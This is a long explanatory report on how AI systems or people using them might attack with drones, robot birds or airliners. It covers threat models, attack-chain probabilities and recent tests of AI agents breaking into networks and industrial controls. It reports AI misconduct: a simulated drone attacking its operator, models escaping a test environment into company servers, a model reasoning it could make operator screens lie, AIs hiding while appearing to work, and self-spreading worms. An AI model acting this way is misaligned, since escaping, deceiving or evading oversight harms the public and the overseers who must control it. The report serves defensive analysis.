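# AI-directed attacks with drone fleets, robot birds and hijacked airliners: how to judge the threat and defend against it

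## The scenario and the machines in it

In one scenario raised in discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence, an AI system, or someone using one, takes control of a large number of aircraft and kills people with them. The aircraft might be small drones that fly as a flock, robots shaped like birds, or passenger jets that a hacker has taken over from their pilots. Hijacking a jet this way would be a cyber-physical attack, which means an attack on computers or signals that causes a physical effect. An attack with a flock of drones might not be, because an attacker who bought the drones would not have to break into anything.

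Lists of AI catastrophes usually put other threats ahead of drones and aircraft. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* includes drones that select targets without human oversight, alongside bioterrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation. The fullest general argument that mentions aircraft is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay about a future in which companies run hundreds of millions of AIs as capable as people. Some of those AIs would operate military drones and aircraft because humans had found it profitable. The essay argues only that the AIs could win if they were hostile and worked together, and it postpones the question of whether they would be hostile.

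### Whose intention the harm serves

People usually conflate three different events in this scenario: an AI acting against its operator's wishes, a person using an AI to attack, and a military using autonomous drones as intended. "Operator" here means the person or organisation that directs an AI system or a fleet of machines.

A chatbot that only answers questions can do little against its operator, so the worry is about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by running software tools themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines which actions it can take. For example, an agent whose harness connects it only to a calendar can't fly a drone or an airliner.

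Researchers call the extreme form of this case loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The report gives three conditions: the system can undermine control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend.

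In a well-known story reported by DroneDJ (2023), a US Air Force officer named Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets. He said that when its trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders to hold fire. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is still a fair illustration of an objective that captures only part of what its designers wanted, but it should not be treated as evidence.

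When a person uses an AI to attack, the AI may do just what its user asks. Bengio and colleagues classify this as malicious use, which means using something to cause harm on purpose. The AI might only help with planning, or it could do more, such as breaking into someone else's computers or steering the machines. The boundary between malicious use and loss of control is blurred, because somebody might instruct an AI to escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists people's deliberate release of highly agentic systems as one route to losing control.

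Military use has the most video footage of the three cases, and people often cite it as a preview of the other two. In June 2025 Ukraine sent cheap drones against several Russian air bases. In *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, Law connected the raid to a future war fought with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals people at nearly all mental work. Pilots fly drones of this type remotely through camera feeds. Machine-learning software reportedly guided these drones to the target area, but they still did what their operator sent them to do.

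The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that this definition depends on the human's role rather than the software's sophistication, and that international forums have no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the use of "autonomous weapons" for several distinct things at once. The American wording may also change, because according to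 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

It is useful to keep the cases apart because they need different defenses. A better shutdown mechanism might stop an agent that no longer follows its instructions, but it does not stop a person who wants the attack to go ahead or a government that decides to use a weapon. The remedies for a government's decision are in law and military command.

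### Owning machines, being entrusted with them, taking them over

Software has to get hold of aircraft somehow. It can do so in three ways, and each leaves the defender with a different job.

The most direct way to control the machines is to own them, by buying or building them. An AI would need people to hold the property and take delivery. Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AIs earn money, recruit human allies by persuasion, deception or threats, and put factories in those allies' names. Human attackers and armies usually own the machines they use.

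An AI can also control machines without a break-in if their owner gives it the job of running them. What it can do with them then depends on what Bengio and colleagues call access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, the actions it has authority to take. A delivery company that lets an agent schedule flights gives it less control than one that lets it redirect drones in the air. The owner sets these limits in advance and can narrow them.

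Takeover means gaining the power to command a machine against its owner's will. The term should be used strictly, because news reports also say "hacked" for much weaker results. Copying a drone's video only reads its data, and jamming its radio so that it lands only disrupts it; neither lets an attacker tell the drone where to go. Giuseppe Serio, who works for the security company Upstream, says in Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* that even with AI, an attacker still needs a vulnerability, an exposed interface or a weak configuration.

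The routes can combine. Cold Takes raises the possibility that AIs could help manufacture robots with hidden back doors, which would let someone else take control of the robots after they are sold.

A fleet is many machines managed by one owner or one service. Takeover is more dangerous with a fleet because whoever commands the service might command every machine that obeys it. A fleet differs from a swarm, or flock, in which the drones adjust their movements to one another without a pilot for each. A hundred drones, each flying a prewritten route, may look like a flock from the ground, but if one strayed, its neighbours would keep to their routes.

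### What flies a drone

*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) uses UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) for the drone aircraft alone and UAS (unmanned aerial system) for the aircraft and everything it needs to operate. It divides the system into hardware, software, network link, ground control station and cloud.

A drone's onboard gyroscopes measure rotation, and its accelerometers measure changes in velocity. A barometer gives height from air pressure, a compass gives heading, and a receiver works out position from satellite signals. The autopilot is the software that reads these sensors many times a second, compares the drone's orientation or position with the one requested, and adjusts the motors to correct any difference. On an ordinary four-rotor drone, it runs even when a person holds the controls. When the pilot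 pushes the stick forward, the autopilot works out how fast each rotor must turn.

Robo Raven, a robot bird from the University of Maryland, shows what this layer does. Early versions lacked it, so the pilot had to control the wingbeat's range and rate, the tail angles and the body's orientation all at once. According to ASME's *Engineering a Robotic Bird Like No Other*, once the team added an autopilot with sensors, they could upload a coordinate and the bird would fly there and wait for further commands.

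Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which the American GPS is one system) supplies the position. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and those that civilian drones use are unencrypted, which makes them vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. Both terms also apply to other radio signals, including the drone's command link.

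That link carries commands up to the aircraft and brings video and telemetry (position, battery level and system status) back down. The other end of the link is the ground control station, which may be a handheld controller or a room full of screens. The pilot uses it to plan the route, check the sensors before launch and watch the flight. The station often connects to a cloud service, which stores flight paths, no-fly zones and records of past flights on internet servers. A company with many drones can also use the cloud service to send out missions and software updates.

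Any AI agent sits above all this. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. After a person entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) drew up the mission. It passed parts of the mission to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on the drones, which then issued commands to the flight-control software. The large model never dealt with rotor speeds, so an agent with no skill at flying could direct aircraft if it had access to the layer below.

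### When the link goes

Designers expect a drone to lose its link occasionally and load a procedure for it beforehand. Shrestha and colleagues describe an emergency state in which the aircraft tries to recover the mission or land as safely as it can. Many consumer drones fly back to where they took off when they lose the link.

A drone can also be designed to work without the link. The simplest kind follows a route of stored coordinates, which takes no AI. Shrestha and colleagues call such an aircraft automatic. It flies to the coordinates whether or not the target is still there. Machine vision, software that picks out objects in a camera image, partly removes that limitation. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Ukrainian crew chose a building on screen, "locked in", and released a drone called Bumblebee to finish the attack. The connection dropped on the way down,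 but the drone kept correcting its speed and heading using its own sensors. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, Ukrainian investigators claim that a Russian drone had no radio antenna and that its software, rather than a crew, selected the final target.

If a drone flies without a command link, its operator can no longer call it back or correct a mistaken identification. Armies want such drones because jamming the command link doesn't work against them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russian efforts to mass-produce models with target-homing that resists interference. The missing link also makes a drone harder to hijack, since a hijacker would have to get at the software before launch. If the drone still depends on satellite navigation, that signal can be jammed or spoofed.

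This also affects the defender's equipment. A counter-drone system detects, identifies or stops unwanted drones. CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal, lists electronic jamming, physical barriers, interception by force, and other drones as countermeasures. Barriers and interception work the same way whether or not a person is controlling the drone.

### What a "cyber crow" could be

"Cyber crow" is an informal phrase with no settled technical meaning. It can refer to two things that have little in common as engineering.

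The scenario may involve a robot bird, which is a drone that flaps its wings. It has an autopilot, a battery and usually a radio link, so everything above applies to it. It differs from other drones in its shape. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Robot Revolution Is for the Birds* reports that hawks tore several early Robo Ravens to pieces, and suggests that untrained people might one day fail to notice such robots.

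Or it may mean a biodrone, a live bird with electronics meant to steer it. The Russian company Neiry says it has fitted pigeons with brain implants for this purpose. The animal does the flying, and the electronics can only try to influence where it goes. A bird that merely carries a camera is not a biodrone, because it goes where it likes. The term "cyborg pigeons" is used more broadly, and the same Smithsonian article applies it to birds that two New York architects enlisted to survey the city from the air.

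### Who flies an airliner

The word "autopilot" misleads people because it describes different systems on drones and airliners. On most drones, the pilot's commands always pass through the autopilot before reaching the motors, while an airliner's crew can switch the autopilot on and off.

Two pilots normally sit in the cockpit. One flies while the other watches the instruments and handles the radio, and they swap roles between flights. The electronics they use to navigate, communicate and fly are called avionics. Before departure, the crew load a route into the flight management computer, which holds a database of airways and airports and calculates the path, speeds and fuel. In the air, this computer can send its targets to the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to follow them, while a related system sets engine power. The crew can let the autopilot follow the computed route, dial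 in a heading and altitude themselves, or disconnect it and fly by hand. Even then, software on many modern airliners translates the movement of the pilot's stick into movement of the control surfaces.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving instructions, by voice or text message, which the crew carry out. A controller cannot move the aircraft directly, and the captain may refuse an instruction that would endanger it. Controllers track aircraft using radar and ADS-B, a system by which each aircraft broadcasts its identity and position. As a last defence, the aircraft carries TCAS, a system that warns the crew of a possible collision and gives instructions to climb or descend. If a TCAS instruction conflicts with the controller's, the crew follow TCAS.

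In ordinary service, then, nobody on the ground flies an airliner by radio, so an attacker has no equivalent of a drone's command link to seize. To take over the aircraft in the strict sense, an attacker would have to command the avionics from outside, and whether outside data can reach them depends on how the aircraft's networks are laid out. An attacker could instead give the crew or their instruments false information so that the pilots steer wrongly themselves. The pilots would keep command of the aircraft throughout, but the deception could still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite research in aviation and similar settings on automation bias, the habit of relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny. People with this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. A crew will catch a false reading if they have some independent reason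 to doubt it, such as a second instrument, a call from a controller or the view from the window.

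## Splitting the scenario into steps that can be checked

An attacker who gets false data into the cockpit still fails if the crew catches it in time. An assessor therefore writes the scenario out as a series of steps and looks for separate evidence on each one.

### RAND's method for drones

*How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (Best, Schmid and colleagues, 2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a method of this kind. It combines a list of threat types, a sequence of attack stages and a diagram of the system. The list encourages analysts to look for weak points as a defender would, while the sequence makes them plan as an attacker would.

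The list comes from Adam Shostack's work on software security, and its name, STRIDE, is made of the initials of six threats.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example with a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | A computer poses as the authorised recipient of the drone's data |
| Tampering | Changes part of the system | An intruder alters the drone's files |
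| Repudiation | Denies responsibility | A pilot crashes the drone on purpose and blames the communication network |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data without permission | An outsider watches the drone's video |
| Denial of service | Makes something unavailable | Infected control software stops responding to the pilot |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the owner has not granted | A hijacker passes for the legitimate controller |

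Takeover is one kind of elevation of privilege, but an intruder might also gain privileges without taking over the drone, for example by getting full control of its camera but none of its motors. Spoofing here covers more than false satellite signals. Best and colleagues consider repudiation the least relevant of the six categories to drones. It could matter more once AI agents are involved, since a person who ordered an attack could claim that the software had acted alone.

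The sequence is the "cybersecurity kill chain", which RAND takes from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation of a weakness, installation, command and control, and the final action. A defender may be able to detect the attack at any stage, and early detection usually means less disruption and a cheaper repair, but detection is harder at some stages than at others. When Best and colleagues applied the chain to a test that used false satellite signals against a drone, they concluded that the victim could hardly have noticed the preparation. The drone's receiver could have caught the false signals on arrival if it had been built to check for them.

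The diagram has two halves. One shows the human operator, the drone and its surroundings, with the communications and sensor readings that pass between them. The other traces an attack through five questions: what the harmful code or signal was, how it arrived, where it entered, what failed and what happened as a result.

Best and colleagues state that their analysis does not estimate how likely each threat is. Their tools also deal with cyberattacks. If an attacker buys drones, most of the kill chain does not apply, and the defender has to look for other signs, such as the purchase or the launch.

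### Four questions for any version of the scenario

For fleets, robot birds and airliners alike, the method comes down to four questions.

The attacker needs access to the machine, which could come from owning it, from a job the owner has given to an AI, or from a weakness in the system. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can find and use such weaknesses without help.

Access to a delivery company's systems does not necessarily let an intruder command its drones, so the two need separate checks. An intruder may be able to read the company's flight records without being able to send a drone anywhere.

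One step to check is whether the machines can coordinate. Not every attack requires this, because a single airliner could kill hundreds of people. But if the scenario depends on a swarm that rearranges itself as defenders bring drones down, there must be evidence that drones can do this outside a demonstration. Specialists also disagree about whether swarms count as mass-casualty weapons.

Another step is to check whether the attack would still have its effect once people respond. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot, and a company can suspend its drone service, but the result depends on how quickly they notice and act. A shutdown procedure that takes an hour cannot stop a two-minute flight.

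It also helps to ask what the AI contributes at each step. Defenders can rely on past experience with human attackers only if the AI makes a known attack easier, rather than making a new one possible.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack succeeds only if a person or an AI attempts it, gets access, turns that access into command of the machines, makes them act together and finishes before people stop it. The figures here are invented. If each of these five steps has a probability of 0.5 given the steps before it, the probability of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a probability of 0.9, the result is about 59%. Two assessors could both call every step "quite possible" and still differ this much on the probability of the whole attack.

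The multiplication is valid only if each figure is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is easy to get wrong because the steps often share a cause. In a simple example, half of all drone companies have poor security and half have good security. Each of five steps works 90% of the time against a poorly secured company and 10% of the time against a well-secured one. Someone who studies each step separately across all the companies finds that it works half the time and multiplies to get 3%. The true chance of success against a company picked at random is about 30%, because an attacker who gets past the first step has probably found a company with poor security, where the remaining steps will probably work too.

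The dependence can also help the defender. A clumsy break-in might alert the company, which then grounds its drones before the intruder can use them.

A single chain covers only one route. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 9%. Real routes are rarely independent, since the same counter-drone system might stop both bought and hijacked drones. To map the possible routes, Best and colleagues suggest drawing an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's goal and works back to the steps that might achieve it. For example, someone who wants to watch a drone's video could go after the computer that receives it, the radio link or the online account.

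*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an essay on misleading uses of this arithmetic, discusses the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. The essay accepts that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The mistake was to leave the chance at 50% for each later stage, since a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he had looked.

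Caution makes this worse, because people hesitate to call anything 99% certain and write down 90% instead. Over twenty steps, 90% for each step gives a total probability of 12%, while 99% gives 82%. Anyone who wants to make a threat look negligible can do it by adding steps.

Splitting a claim into steps is still useful despite this problem. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover in stages, acknowledged the problem in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but answered that people who don't split a claim can overlook how many things have to be true at once. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5% but thought that number much too low, then tried to pinpoint where he and Carlsmith disagreed. In a security assessment, the disputed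 step is usually more useful to know than the final percentage, because a defender can often test that step.

### From claim to incident

Evidence for a step can be ranked on a rough scale with four levels, from weakest to strongest. A claim is a statement that something has happened or could happen, without a record that others can check. In a laboratory test, someone makes it happen under controlled conditions, including in simulation. In a field test, someone does it with real equipment in roughly its normal surroundings. In an incident, someone does it to an owner who has not agreed to a test.

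The RAND cases fall at different points on this scale. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed using a drone to gain control of computers on the ground, which is a claim. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the files of a popular consumer drone and deleted some in mid-flight. The team predicted that the drone would most likely crash if an attacker deleted all the files, so the experiment is test evidence for access but only a claim about the crash. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin misled a small unmanned helicopter with false satellite signals in a field test.

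Best and colleagues also cite a list of 26 documented exploits against drones, most of which did not require great skill. The list is good evidence that drones are vulnerable, but weak evidence of how often criminals attack them, because researchers and hobbyists choose which exploits to demonstrate.

The story of the American drone that "killed its operator" shows how a claim can be mistaken for a test result. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Colonel Tucker Hamilton told it at a conference in London, the Royal Aeronautical Society summarised his talk in a blog post, and extracts spread on Twitter. The extracts gave no date, system name or number of trials, but they sounded like a test report because Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described in the past tense how "we trained the system" and what it did next.

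Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes the Air Force's denial. That denial alone would not settle the matter, since the Air Force had an interest in making it, but Hamilton himself told the Society that he "misspoke" about a thought experiment. According to the Society's correction, quoted by PolitiFact, the idea came from outside the military.

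Hamilton said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but the claim is still untested. Even a real simulation would have shown only how software pursues points in a laboratory, not whether an actual drone could find its operator or had any means of attacking without permission.

### Karnofsky's argument that AI could win

Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes is about whether AIs could "defeat" humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is a far larger event than an attack with aircraft. He assumes the AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other, so he in effect sets the probability of the first step to 1 and estimates the rest.

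Earlier versions of the argument, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, involve an AI much more intelligent than any human, which might invent weapons no army could resist. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system, around 2036 in his example, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

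Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe to run, either on property held by human allies or on a company's own servers while appearing to do their work. Others object that no single AI could dominate if many companies and governments have AIs. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against people. He expects warning signs, but points out that revolutions can turn from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

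All of these replies assume that the AIs cooperate. If AIs from rival companies did not trust each other, or if some reported the others, switching off the servers would be a much better defence. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions the assumption that the AIs are hostile, raising five challenges to mathematical results that people use to argue that AIs with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, there is less reason to believe the first step, although it could still be true for other reasons.

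Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubts the later steps, arguing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would not be easy even for an AI. According to The Sociable's summary of RAND's research, the AI would need to have that objective and be able to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, keep running without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Vermeer counts requirements that must all be met, while Karnofsky counts routes, only one of which has to work. Both approaches are legitimate, and how likely an AI is to succeed depends on whether the routes run into the same obstacles.

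Vermeer's objection is less reassuring for an attack with drones or airliners, because a person could supply the objective and the AI would not have to outlive its maintainers. The remaining requirement is access to the machines. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also says existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could reduce the danger if people applied it properly.

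### What national security professionals expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 people with national security expertise about such risks between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%, but 87% put the chance at 10% or more.

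The respondents distinguished loss of control from disaster. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers on both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk society should accept, 61% placed the risk at or above their own limit. When ranking threats from AI, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

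Most of the respondents had worked for the US government, so the survey is useful for learning what officials worry about, but it is weaker as a forecast. The institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which probably brought in people already concerned about AI. All the respondents were based in the United States, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. On the scale of evidence, an expert's estimate is a claim rather than a test, and so is the average of a hundred estimates. The 33% also can't be used to calculate the risk from hijacked aircraft, since an AI could escape control without hijacking any.

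A smaller group of 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered whether operators could regain control of an AI that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. They answered before companies disclosed, later in July and in August, that AI models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems.

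## Can an AI agent break into machines that move?

In the best known of those incidents, OpenAI models taking a hacking test in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

To move a machine, an attacker who has broken into a server must still reach the electronics that drive its motors or control surfaces and get them to carry out commands. Most of the evidence on whether AI agents can do this comes from factories and utilities rather than aircraft.

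Engineers call the computers that monitor and control machinery operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) explained that hackers found OT difficult because it has an unusual structure, uses proprietary communication protocols, and mixes industrial equipment with ordinary computers. They also thought machine learning could change how attackers work.

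### Getting into the network

An agent usually has to get through an ordinary computer network before it reaches any machinery, and some models can now do that without help. In September 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the tests. Each model controlled its own computer and tried to break into a defended corporate network, issuing commands one at a time with no supporting software. The firm divided the intrusion into seven stages, ending with administrator control of the whole network. It scored the models using the network's logs rather than the models' own reports.

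All but one of the models got in. Four gained full control, but three of them did so only when the firm first gave them login details that an attacker might steal from an employee. The fourth, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, also gained full control without login details.

The other half of the index measures whether a model can find flaws in software without seeing the source code. One test used a small program with a planted flaw, and the other used a large library in real use with a genuine, unreported flaw. According to the report, nine frontier models scored zero on the genuine flaw. One of them analysed the faulty component correctly but judged it safe. Yet according to the same paragraph, Anthropic's frontier models spotted the flaw, and Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* suggests that the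 zero applies to the scoring rather than to every attempt. Alternatively, the nine may not have included Mythos, which scored 74 for finding flaws, while the next best model scored 43.

On either reading, nearly every model failed on the genuine flaw. This matters for aircraft because an attacker would probably have to find new weaknesses to get into well-maintained avionics, whereas publicly known ones are often enough to get into a poorly maintained office network.

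That obstacle is shrinking, though. The index update that Booz Allen (2026) published on October 28 covered 30 models, three of which had reached what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability. Claude Opus 5 ranked first. It gained full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without login details, and set a new high for finding flaws in real software. The best Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. The Chinese model that scored 70 runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor it or cut it off.

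Testing models alone also understates what a determined attacker could do. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of the original 18 models, but it rivalled Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness. An assessor who considers only the attacker's model could therefore misjudge the threat.

Booz Allen sells defences against these attacks. It published the index alongside a product called Vellox Labs Guile and told investors that the two are part of one approach to cyber defence. The firm says that coordinated countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this figure.

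### From the network to a robotic arm

The index doesn't cover anything beyond the corporate network. In a second study, Booz Allen tested whether models could get from there to industrial equipment. The Greek technology site Infocom dates the study to October 6, 2026, and reports that the firm calls its findings preliminary.

The firm ran the tests in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that simulated a manufacturing plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, along with a SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant. The network had separate zones for the office and for production, with others in between, as in a working factory.

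Booz Allen used two leading models, which it declined to name. It gave them the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advice about industrial systems.

The models met the objectives in all eight scenarios. In the last one, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped its safety zones and limits of movement, and moved the arm, all within minutes. A single controlled movement does not show that the agent could have pushed the arm past those limits.

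In another run, a model got from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the machinery in just over 16 minutes. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, the run started from a perimeter that was already compromised, so the time may not include the first break-in. That still leaves a security team very little time to notice an alarm, work out what it means and get permission to disconnect something.

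People approved every exploit and every action that could have had a physical effect. These approvals hardly matter if the concern is a person using an AI to attack, because the attacker would give them too. The approvals may have made the models look slightly better than they are, if a reviewer ever rejected an action that would have failed or broken something. For an AI that acts against its operator, the study is evidence only of ability, since the models stopped for approval as instructed.

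The models also recovered from mistakes. One of them altered the wrong version of an operator's display, saw that the screens had not changed, then found and took over the version the control room was using. It also discovered that one part of the SCADA system had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model inferred that by controlling this part, it could command the equipment and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that this was only an inference and that the model did not deceive a real operator. If the inference is right, the danger resembles that of a false instrument reading in a cockpit.

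The laboratory's firewalls, separation between zones and security software slowed the models, blocked some of their actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller rejected a command to stop, at least at first. In one run, a motor would not start remotely because of a local control setting. The models often found another way, but mostly through old weaknesses, such as passwords unchanged since installation and devices that accept commands without checking who sent them. According to Help Net Security, a skilled engineer could have made the same moves. But the models did in one run what used to take several specialists and days of work.

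Owners can remove many of these weaknesses with ordinary security work. The firm recommends stricter separation between zones, less remote access, an end to default and reused passwords, and monitoring for changes to the controllers. It also advises plants to keep tested backups of their control software and practise restoring it.

Eurasia Review gives good reasons for caution about the study. The firm chose the objectives and the test site, it did not name the models, and nobody has independently replicated the results. Achieving all eight objectives therefore does not establish a success rate for real factories, where the result would depend on the layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards. Booz Allen also has a direct commercial interest, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises industrial security services and more than 500 completed assessments. These limits don't cast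 doubt on the robotic arm's movement, but they leave open how often the models would succeed in a plant that someone else had built.

### Attack plans and real attacks

Frenos, another cybersecurity company, tested how well models plan attacks on industrial systems, with more mixed results. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, it ran 16,980 tests on ten models, and 2,520 of those tests asked for a complete plan. The three best commercial models produced a workable plan about 90% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American one managed 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

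*Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives a much lower range for full success by the top three models, 17.9% to 31.9%. Part of the gap may arise because, according to Frenos, the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan like that can look convincing and still fail. Frenos gave the models information about simulated sites, and it stressed that the study did not show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on another study, in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

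A real attack in Mexico did not get as far as the laboratory tests. In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The attacker gained access to an office network, and the AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to the machinery's controls, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

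Hackers can cause physical damage without AI. Help Net Security reports that over six months in 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. They show that intruders can get from a network to the machinery it controls, and a model that can do a skilled intruder's work would let more people attempt such attacks.

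Attackers have already automated some intrusions against websites. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which found a system of cooperating agents set up to attack French entertainment, media and educational sites. The agents developed exploits and deployed them without anyone's approval. The article names intended targets but no victims, so the case is stronger evidence that attackers will let agents act unsupervised than that the agents succeed. The article also says that attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from about eight a month a year earlier. That increase could have causes other than AI.

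Even together, these results do not show that an AI agent can carry out an unattended attack on machinery at a site whose owner has not arranged a test. In the Booz Allen laboratory, models moved machinery while people approved each risky action, and in Google's case, agents acted without approval but against websites.

### Models that copy themselves between devices

An AI company can cut off an attacker who uses a model in its data centre. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team investigated whether small models could spread without a data centre. Tom's Guide reports that the models in its experiment copied themselves across off-brand Android TV boxes and smart ovens.

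A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine. Worms have existed for decades, but programmers usually had to adapt them to each kind of device in advance. An AI worm might work out for itself how an unfamiliar device operates.

The experiment is a long way from an infected fleet of drones. Giuseppe Serio of Upstream told Tom's Guide that Anthropic has not demonstrated such an attack on a real fleet of robots, vehicles or drones. He said the models were slow, needed considerable resources and ran under simplified conditions. To spread, a worm needs a way into each device and a path from one device to the next. Warehouse robots that share a network and a management system might offer that path.

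According to Serio, separate controllers often handle a vehicle's steering and braking, so a worm on the main computer might not be able to operate either. But it could use up the computing power the machine needs to detect obstacles. A warehouse robot might respond by stopping, which is usually safe, but a drone in the air has no equally simple option.

An AI worm should be easier to notice than an ordinary one, because even a small model is a large file. Serio lists three warning signs: unusual model transfers, unexpected communication between devices, and strange battery or temperature readings. One strange reading may mean nothing, but the same reading on hundreds of machines at once suggests something is spreading.

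### How far this applies to drones and airliners

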